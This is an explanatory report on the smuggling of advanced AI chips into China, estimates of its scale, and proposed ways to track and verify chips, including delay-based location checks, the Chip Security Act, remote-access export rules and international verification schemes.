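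A chip found in the wrong place is much better evidence than a missing one. In November 2026 Bloomberg found that a Shanghai company had pledged a GB300 rack, which contains 72 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, as collateral for a $14 million bank loan. A public warranty database linked the serial number in the loan papers to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Exporting such a rack to China requires an American licence, and it is unclear whether anyone had obtained one. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted the hardware, according to the second-hand summary in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). The rack is firm evidence of Blackwell chips in Shanghai, but it does not account for any of the 50,000.

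### The state of the case against Megaspeed

Megaspeed denies diverting any chips. In December 2025 it said that the US Commerce Department, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites and found no evidence of illegal transfers. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The company has not disclosed how many GPUs it owns.

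The US authorities have not endorsed Megaspeed's claim that it was cleared. In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and carried out an on-site check with Singaporean officials in June. According to MeriTalk's account of the statement, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Nvidia was thus publicly defending Megaspeed's record six months after it stopped selling to the company.

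On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them controlled American technology, and officials will start from a "presumption of denial", according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips, as quoted in Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. That wording lets the department act on a risk without finding that any diversion has occurred. After the listing, NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* noted that the Justice Department had not charged Megaspeed.

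On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to House members that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Later that day he acknowledged that smugglers had taken some Nvidia chips there, without naming Megaspeed, according to lawmakers quoted in The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, the focus of public attention in November, led to him losing his job for eleven days but has no bearing on the number of chips.

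When Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later, its chairman, Tim Scott, said in his opening statement that the country's security had been jeopardised and still was (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The public evidence that smuggling takes place is strong, but the evidence that Megaspeed took part is mainly a discrepancy in chip counts.

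### Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling

Epoch AI's report of April 2026 is the fullest public attempt to estimate how much compute smugglers have taken into China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated this in two ways, one working from the exporting side and the other from the market inside China.

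On the exporting side, it listed every case of alleged diversion from 2024 and 2025 that it could find in indictments and press reports. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them dominate:

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| All other cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |

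The Supermicro figure covers everything that prosecutors say went to the pass-through company, worth $2.5 billion. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though it also alleges that most of the servers ended up there. Scaling the Supermicro figure down to that $510 million and leaving out Megaspeed would reduce the list's total from 282,000 H100e to about 60,000. That count would be too strict for a best guess, but it shows how much of the total depends on two cases that no court has decided.

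Epoch allows for uncertainty in the reported cases. It values the Supermicro diversion at between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, lets the Megaspeed figure fall as low as zero, and applies a further discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80%. It then divides the result by a detection rate, the share of all diverted compute that investigators and journalists have discovered.

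No one has measured that rate. Epoch based its guess partly on the rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be discovered more often than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover the earlier shipments. Its main text gives a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives a median of 24.5% and an interval of 10% to 60%.

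A simplified calculation shows how much the guess matters. Suppose that 130,000 H100e from the listed cases really reached China:

| Detection rate | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 |

The difference between the text and the footnote affects the low estimates but barely changes the middle ones. Epoch's own model uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random thousands of times and collects the results. The diversion route gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

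The other method starts from the sellers. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found 70 to 100 distributors offering restricted chips in China in 2024. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sells in a year. For chips per seller, it usually uses a range of 204 to 12,000. Values near the middle, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, would give 120,000 chips a year. The low ends of the 2024 ranges would give fewer than 8,000, and the high ends 1.8 million.

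For the months in 2025 when the United States restricted the H20, the model allows for larger sellers, because the Financial Times reported that one had sold almost $400 million worth of chips. Epoch then assumes that about 82% of chips go through the market and scales the result up to include the rest. The median estimate from this method is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

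The two routes roughly agree, which is some reassurance, since every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer. But the routes share some evidence. Several smugglers appear on both lists, and the servers that reporters saw on sale in China may include some from the Supermicro case.

Epoch combines the two routes by averaging their random draws, with more weight on diversion. The resulting interval is narrower, and its lower end of 290,000 is higher than that of either route. Averaging reduces error when the two routes' errors are independent. If both routes rely on the same newspapers' sense of the trade's size, the true uncertainty is wider than the published interval.

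### How the other estimates compare

Epoch's estimate is somewhat higher than two earlier ones. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended that work to 2025.

| Estimate, in H100e | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
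|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk treated CNAS's 140,000 chips as equal in power to H100s. Epoch assumes that about a third were older A100s, each worth roughly a third of an H100, which gives a total of 103,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch assumes a larger share of Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does, and a B200, a common Blackwell model, counts as about 2.5 H100s.

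The same assumption affects the Megaspeed figure. Epoch converts the 50,000 missing chips into 111,000 H100e by assuming that 80% were B200s. If only half were, the total would be about 88,000 H100e.

All three estimates fall well inside one another's intervals, but this is weak confirmation because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS result, and Epoch's resale method uses CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and the sales of each. An error in CNAS's assumptions would therefore affect all three.

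A single news story can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public. ChinaTalk also did not subtract chips that had burnt out, so its total covers all the chips that entered China over the years, and fewer may still work.

Direct records document far fewer chips. Besides the 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and institutes, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or around 400 chips at $34,000 each. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents named. The shipments show that the routes exist and where they run, but they don't help in choosing between 290,000 and 1.6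 million H100e.

Nvidia played down the problem for years. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, said that Huang had long called chip smuggling "fake news". Smuggling could be a minor part of Nvidia's sales, since the estimates put the smuggled chips at 3% of the world's compute, but those chips would be about a third of the compute in China. Even the low end of Epoch's interval is roughly a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself.

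None of these totals includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk put at about a million H100e, more than twice its figure for smuggling. The United States did not extend its licensing rules to cover much of these rentals until November 2026.

### South Africa and Iraq

Discrepancies turned out very differently in two disarmament cases. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. The inspectors had to judge whether the list was complete, although they had never monitored the plant that enriched the uranium for the weapons.

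They set out to reconstruct how much the plant could have produced. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, but does not create any. All the uranium-235 that goes into the plant has to come out again in the enriched product, in the depleted leftovers (called tails) or in waste. Ignoring waste, the product from one tonne of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, is:

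product = 1,000 kg × (0.711 − tails %) ÷ (product % − tails %)

If the product is 90% uranium-235 and the tails are 0.30%, a tonne of natural uranium yields 4.58 kg. If the tails are really 0.35%, it yields 4.03 kg, or 12% less. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the tails could therefore substantially change the calculated amount of bomb material. These figures are illustrative, but the inspectors faced the same difficulty, and their first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy.

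IAEA inspectors resolved the discrepancy using the South African enrichment plant's daily operating records, measurements of the leftover uranium and interviews with the people who had run the programme. President F. W. de Klerk publicly disclosed the weapons in March 1993, which made the interviews much easier. That September the IAEA reported that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with what South Africa had declared, and that it had found no sign that the list was incomplete. The IAEA could not prove that no material was hidden, but it had several kinds of evidence that would have been hard to falsify together.

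A similar check is possible for chip production. Each H100 uses five stacks of specialised memory, so the memory makers' sales limit how many H100s can exist. Once the chips leave the factory, the inspector has no physical law to check the count against and has to rely on serial numbers and invoices.

After its defeat in 1991, Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons to United Nations inspectors and let them supervise the destruction. It hid part of the stock, secretly destroyed much of the hidden part that summer, and kept too few records to prove the destruction later.

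The chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, described one of the resulting gaps to the Security Council in January 2003. Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, when it was at war with Iran for most of the time. According to an Iraqi air force document, 13,000 were dropped. The difference was 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February Blix told the Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but added that he could not rule out the possibility.

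An American-led coalition invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. Troops did find about 5,000 chemical shells, rockets and bombs between 2004 and 2011, all made before 1991 and many corroded. The discrepancies had come mostly from poor records and unwitnessed destruction, and to a small extent from weapons that the Iraqi authorities had lost track of.

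The governments that read the gaps as hidden weapons had some grounds for suspicion, because Iraq had repeatedly lied to inspectors. But they mistakenly treated the amount unaccounted for as an amount Iraq held. An error in any term of the calculation can produce a discrepancy, so showing that someone holds the items requires separate evidence, such as, for chips, a serial number in a Shanghai loan agreement.

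A gap is weaker evidence of a hidden stock when honest holders often have gaps too. Suppose 10 out of 100 large chip importers divert chips, and 9 of those 10 show a gap. If the 90 honest importers keep poor records and 30% of them also show a gap, there are 27 honest importers with gaps, and only a quarter of all importers with a gap are diverting chips. If better records cut the honest rate to 5%, or 4.5 importers on average, two-thirds of those with a gap are diverting. Requiring importers to record resales, failures and storage would therefore make later gaps more informative, even if the records did not directly expose any diversion.

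A balance can also close while a large stock exists elsewhere. Through the 1980s the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order, while Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment at other sites.

Megaspeed's census faces both problems. If the law firm counts the GPUs on site and finds 86,000, it will confirm Nvidia's figure without explaining the other 50,000. To account for those, the firm would have to get the serial numbers of everything Megaspeed imported, using the sellers' records and not Megaspeed's, and trace each missing unit to a warehouse, a buyer or a scrapyard.

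## Locating hidden chips and restricting their use

A census of Megaspeed's GPUs would show where the chips were on the day of the count, but someone could move them that night. To track chips throughout their working lives, an authority needs a check it can repeat every week without visiting the site. The leading candidate is to time how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

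The method relies on a secret key, a long number that the manufacturer stores inside the chip. With this key the chip can sign a message, which means computing a second number that nobody without the key could produce but that anyone can check. Modern GPUs can already prove their identity in this way, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which draws on an explanation by Erich Grunewald, co-author of the CNAS smuggling estimate. The authority sets up "landmark servers", which are trusted computers at known addresses. A check has four steps:

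1. The landmark server picks a random number, sends it to the chip and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature, which confirms which chip answered.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

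A server can calculate the maximum distance to a chip by sending it a random number and timing the signed reply. The number has to be random so that the holder cannot have the chip sign answers in advance. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km from the server. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run straight, routers delay data and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond lost in these ways adds 100 km to the calculated limit.

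Suppose a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, has a licence for a thousand H100s. A landmark server across the strait in Singapore should receive replies from the chips within a few milliseconds of querying them. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. The holder can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the line was busy, so the server can repeat the check and use the fastest reply.

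Radio and laser signals travel through air about 1.5 times as fast as light travels through fibre, and a determined smuggler might build such a link. A cautious authority would therefore use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit from 1,000 km to 1,500 km and still rules out Shenzhen. The method is weaker near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server there would need to receive an answer over fibre within 1.5 milliseconds, including signing time, to confirm that a chip had not crossed the border.

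### What a delay check misses

The method cannot find a chip that is switched off or disconnected, because the chip cannot reply. The authority can tell only that the chip is not replying, and not whether it has been smuggled, has broken or is still in its crate. A missing reply therefore raises the same difficulty as a gap in the accounts, since honest holders produce both. A smuggled chip can also be useful without the internet. The chips in a cluster have to exchange data with one another, but a training run can go on for weeks without any outside connection.

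Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can defeat the check. They load the key onto an ordinary computer in Johor, which answers the landmark server within a few milliseconds while the chip works in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer in Johor would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, making its answer too slow. The method's security therefore depends on how hard it is to extract keys. If a thief needs a laboratory and several days for each chip, extracting 50,000 keys is hardly practical, but a software flaw that exposes the keys of an entire product line would leave almost no work per chip.

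The check also does not show who is using the chip. The chips that Alibaba rented from Megaspeed in Malaysia could have responded to every challenge promptly and from the right place.

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. The Act would require chipmakers to know where their advanced processors are and, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports, to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three kinds of evidence about location that the bill accepts: inspections of the premises, sworn statements by companies, and signals that the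 processor sends when it goes online.

If the final law lets companies choose among sworn statements, inspections and signals, they could satisfy it with sworn statements, the weakest of the three. A company that is diverting chips will presumably also sign a false statement, so sworn statements mainly help prosecutors afterwards. Inspectors are harder to deceive, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few staff to carry out inspections. MIT Technology Review judged signals the hardest method to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that they were also the cheapest.

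As of 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed, had agreed the day before to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The chip bill would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" in advanced AI chips sent abroad. An inventory system might be little more than a well-kept ledger, so the chip bill's effect would depend heavily on the regulations the department writes.

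Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as software for customers to monitor their chips' performance across several data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that it could also show which country the chips were in. Each of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs leaves the factory with a digital certificate. The software collects the GPU's power draw, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs the data with the certificate and sends them to a verification server that Nvidia runs, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese summary of an article in The Register.

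On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive faced House members, Nvidia announced that it would require certain neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department could audit the results. It also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

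Nvidia has not said what share of its total sales that number represents. If half of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 were Nvidia's, the tool covers about 1% of the company's chips, and less if 2026 sales are included. Megaspeed alone imported roughly as many chips as the tool covers. The first users are also unrepresentative, since customers who install tracking software voluntarily are unlikely to be smugglers. The new requirement is better targeted because it applies to neoclouds, the kind of company from which chips have allegedly gone missing, but it leaves out other buyers.

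Another weakness of the arrangement is that Nvidia collects the evidence about its own customers. Nvidia kept defending Megaspeed in public even after it had stopped selling to the company. An auditor who could send challenges directly to the chips would not have to rely on a seller with a commercial interest in the answer.

### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had privately told congressional staff in 2025 that locating chips would take entirely new technology, according to former staffers who spoke to Semafor and are cited in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

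Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when chip tracking was discussed, Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Foster's recollection would be weak evidence by itself, but developers have demonstrated the technique on H100s, and Nvidia has since announced that some customers must run software that does much the same thing. That makes it hard to argue that tracking a cooperative customer's chips is infeasible. Nobody has published a test of whether the technique would withstand a state trying to extract the keys.

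Nvidia also told the staffers that a holder could easily fake a chip's location. This is true of an internet address, which anyone can disguise in minutes with a commercial service. A measured delay is harder to fake, because the holder would first have to extract the key. But if Fleet Intelligence only passes on a delay measured by software on the customer's machine, the customer may be able to alter the figure before the chip signs it. A landmark server that does its own timing avoids this.

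The company's lobbyists also warned that tracking would create security holes, and its chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers". Software with access to machines in thousands of data centres is an attractive target, and a stolen map of chip locations would be useful to a thief or an air force. But a delay check only requires the chip to sign a number. It does not need access to the customer's models or any means of turning the chip off. The warning about kill switches applies to a stronger kind of control than the Chip Security Act, which would provide no power to disable even a diverted chip.

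Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that the diversion discovered so far was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. The known cases are small relative to that capacity, but Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling, including undiscovered cases, is not small.

### Licences to operate a chip

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require anyone running an advanced processor to have a licence, and each processor to verify its licence before connecting. Under the Chip Security Act, the authority loses track of a chip that stops communicating, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. An operating licence could instead make such a chip eventually stop working.

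In a simple version, the authority might sign a short licence file that names one chip and an expiry date 90 days ahead. When the chip starts up, its circuits would check the signature and the date, and block heavy computation if the licence had expired. The operator would obtain a new file every three months, perhaps after a successful location check. A smuggler who took the chip to an unapproved site could then use it for at most 90 days. The chip would need a clock that its holder cannot turn back and circuits that the holder cannot bypass.

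Foster has not published a text, so it is unclear whether a chip would have to verify its licence only when it joins an outside network or would need a valid licence to compute at all. A smuggler could avoid the first kind of check indefinitely by running the chip in an isolated cluster, but this would not work against the second. Either way, the millions of chips already sold would stay outside the scheme unless their makers could add the check with a software update, which smugglers would have good reason to refuse.

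Whoever issues the licences could also abuse that power by refusing to renew them for a political opponent or an allied country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that if a tool for checking chips can also disable them, several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

### Renting chips from abroad

A delay check cannot reveal who is using a chip, so an authority that wants to know has to ask the data centre. The Commerce Department's rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, takes this approach. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security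 Council wrote it.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the party making the transfer knows that a data centre will use them to provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is located. BIS will decide applications case by case.

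The rule also applies when the use of a chip changes after delivery. For example, a data centre in Thailand that bought its chips for local hospitals needs a licence once it rents them to a Chinese developer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. It separately requires licences for shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. Companies with American parent companies are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting duties.

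Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

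12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats, is close to this. The threshold is low compared with the 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so any customer training a large model would exceed it. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system. A customer could stay below it by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. However, training a single large model requires fast links between all the chips, so the separate clusters would be a poor substitute for one cluster of 7,000.

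Hiding the customer is a more promising way to evade the controls. A company in Singapore with a local director may be renting chips on behalf of a Chinese developer, and the data centre may not know. BIS therefore expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a centre's refusal to supply this information is a red flag, which the exporter must resolve before shipping anything. These checks rely on documents, so they have the same weakness as a seller's invoices.

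The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had then supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked that power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia has said it supports legislation to provide explicit authority, and one of the other bills attached to the defence package contains provisions on remote access. If these provisions pass, the doubt about BIS's authority will matter less.

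The same rule extended control over the use of chips but removed an export category for model weights. The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Location checks, operating licences and rental rules apply to chips whose holders are known and respond to inquiries. Finding an undeclared cluster is a different task, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate goal of verification, alongside checking that declared work is what the holder claims and that no known data centre is doing undeclared work.

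The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, has published a draft treaty that depends on finding nearly all the world's AI chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that police and intelligence agencies combine supply-chain tracing, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers, public sources and spying. Each method works best on a different kind of site.

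*Supply-chain tracing* follows chips by serial number from the factory onwards. It works as well for a dozen chips as for a hundred thousand, but it stops working when a resale leaves the investigator with only the name of a defunct company.

*Power data* can reveal a large site wherever its chips came from. With cooling and networking, an H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 of them draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and the grid operator will have had to build a connection for it. A thousand H100s draw 1.4 megawatts, about what a medium-sized factory might use. Sixteen draw about 22 kilowatts, less than half the output of a common roadside car charger.

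Electricity figures are more useful when investigators can compare them with the number of chips a data centre declares. A data centre that reports 10,000 H100s should draw about 14 megawatts. If its bills show a steady 30, an inspector can ask what is using the other 16, which could power about 11,000 more H100s or a hall of ordinary web servers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both their GPU imports and their power use, which would make this comparison possible. A site with its own gas turbines would not appear in the grid operator's figures, but its gas supplier might have records of its fuel use.

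*Satellite images* show the halls, cooling equipment and substations of a large data centre, often during construction, but not whose chips are inside or whether the halls contain AI chips at all. They could also miss 5,000 chips installed in a disused part of a steelworks, because the building, power line and waste heat were already there. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information only as supplements to stronger methods.

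*Inspections* can settle what is inside a building, provided that inspectors know which building to enter. Some arms-control treaties allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors may demand entry to an undeclared site at short notice. These are a way to follow up a lead, since a country has far too many warehouses to inspect at random. If the holder learns of the visit beforehand, inspectors may find only racks, as the Indonesian police did at the premises of Megaspeed's subsidiary.

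*Whistleblowers* become more likely as a project grows. A secret cluster of many thousands of chips needs electricians, network engineers, guards and managers. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance a year of reporting it, a rate invented for illustration. With 50 people, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With 200 people it is about 87%, and with three people running two servers in a garage it is about 3%.

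Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computers without the other side's consent, so a government can start looking for hidden chips before any treaty exists. But it may not be able to convince other governments of what it finds. After the faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons, they have reason to ask for the evidence, and publishing it would expose the source.

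### Tracking chips or finding buildings

Whether an authority should put more effort into tracking chips or finding buildings depends mainly on the size of cluster it is worried about. Frontier training in 2026 occupies buildings that are hard to hide, and Epoch AI's unofficial catalogue of data centres shows how much outsiders can find without any legal powers. At that scale, searching for buildings has the great advantage of not depending on anyone's records, so it can expose a cluster of chips that a state made in a secret factory.

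Below about a thousand chips, this advantage disappears. The building and its power draw are ordinary, so only the chips distinguish the site. To control small clusters, an authority has to follow the chips from the factory or rely on people who know where they went. Resale records for existing chips are patchy. Scher and colleagues want to start tracking new chips at the factory while agencies are still looking for the old ones.

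Each search can also be used to check the other. If investigators cannot trace 50,000 H100s, they can look for an unexplained load of about 70 megawatts, which is roughly what the chips would draw if they were all running at one site. If no such load exists in the countries under suspicion, the chips are dispersed or in storage, or the count was wrong.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ask how two states that distrust each other could verify rules about AI. They consider only large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips over several months. From the literature and 18 interviews with experts they derive six largely independent "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

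| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps traces of its own work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
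| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices indicate how much computing took place, and trusted chips rerun samples of the declared work | Someone has to build the sensors and a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well the accomplices lie |
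| Intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other parties cannot easily check the findings |

The sensor layer checks declared computing against measured use, much as nuclear accounting does for nuclear material. Suppose a meter shows that a data centre used enough electricity in a month for 10²⁵ FLOP, but the operator has declared jobs totalling only 7 × 10²⁴. The remaining 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have gone into an undeclared training run, or they may never have been performed, because badly written software wastes electricity while chips wait for data. To tell which, inspectors would need a good model of how efficiently each declared job should run, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

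A tap or a power meter collects data only where somebody has attached it. Finding hidden sites therefore depends mostly on the layers that rely on people, at least until chips can reliably report their own location. States could also introduce these layers soonest, since a whistleblower needs a telephone number and legal protection but no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research has advanced considerably. Their paper is an early draft without formal peer review, and the case that the six layers would work together rests on their design and has not yet been tested in a trial.

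### MIRI's plan to gather the chips

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e together outside monitored facilities. The coalition would first locate existing chips, then move the larger clusters to sites where inspectors are permanently present. The inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

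Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but a single standard server can exceed the limit of 16 H100e. A server with eight B200s, at about 2.5 H100e each, amounts to 20 H100e and would have to move to a monitored site. Many universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies own at least one such server or will soon. The coalition would therefore have to collect machines from thousands of law-abiding owners, as well as search for the few who hide them.

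In return, inspections would be much simpler. An inspector who found a thousand chips would only have to check whether the building was on the list, because a cluster of that size outside a monitored facility would be a violation whatever its purpose. The plan would give chip inspectors a clear line, as bomb-grade enrichment does for nuclear inspectors. It leaves open whether clusters of 16 H100e are too small to be dangerous.

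The obstacle is more political than technical. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the will to sign such an agreement, and offer a staged version that begins with more modest steps. They also warn that delay makes the search harder, because more chips spread to more places every quarter. Holders who saw the agreement coming would have time to hide chips before the first inspection.

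### What a fruitless search is worth

Suppose a government suspects that another state has a hidden cluster of several thousand chips. It puts the probability at 20%. It then searches with five methods, such as supply-chain tracing, power data, satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence, and each has a 30% chance of finding the cluster if it exists. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured such rates for AI chips. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five miss a real cluster is:

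0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168

Together they have an 83% chance of finding it, although each alone would probably fail. If all five find nothing, the government should lower its suspicion using Bayes' rule, which compares how likely this outcome is with and without a cluster:

probability of a cluster after finding nothing = (0.20 × 0.168) ÷ (0.20 × 0.168 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 4%

The suspicion has fallen from one in five to one in twenty-five. This drop is why combining mediocre methods is attractive, and why Baker and colleagues want several independent layers.

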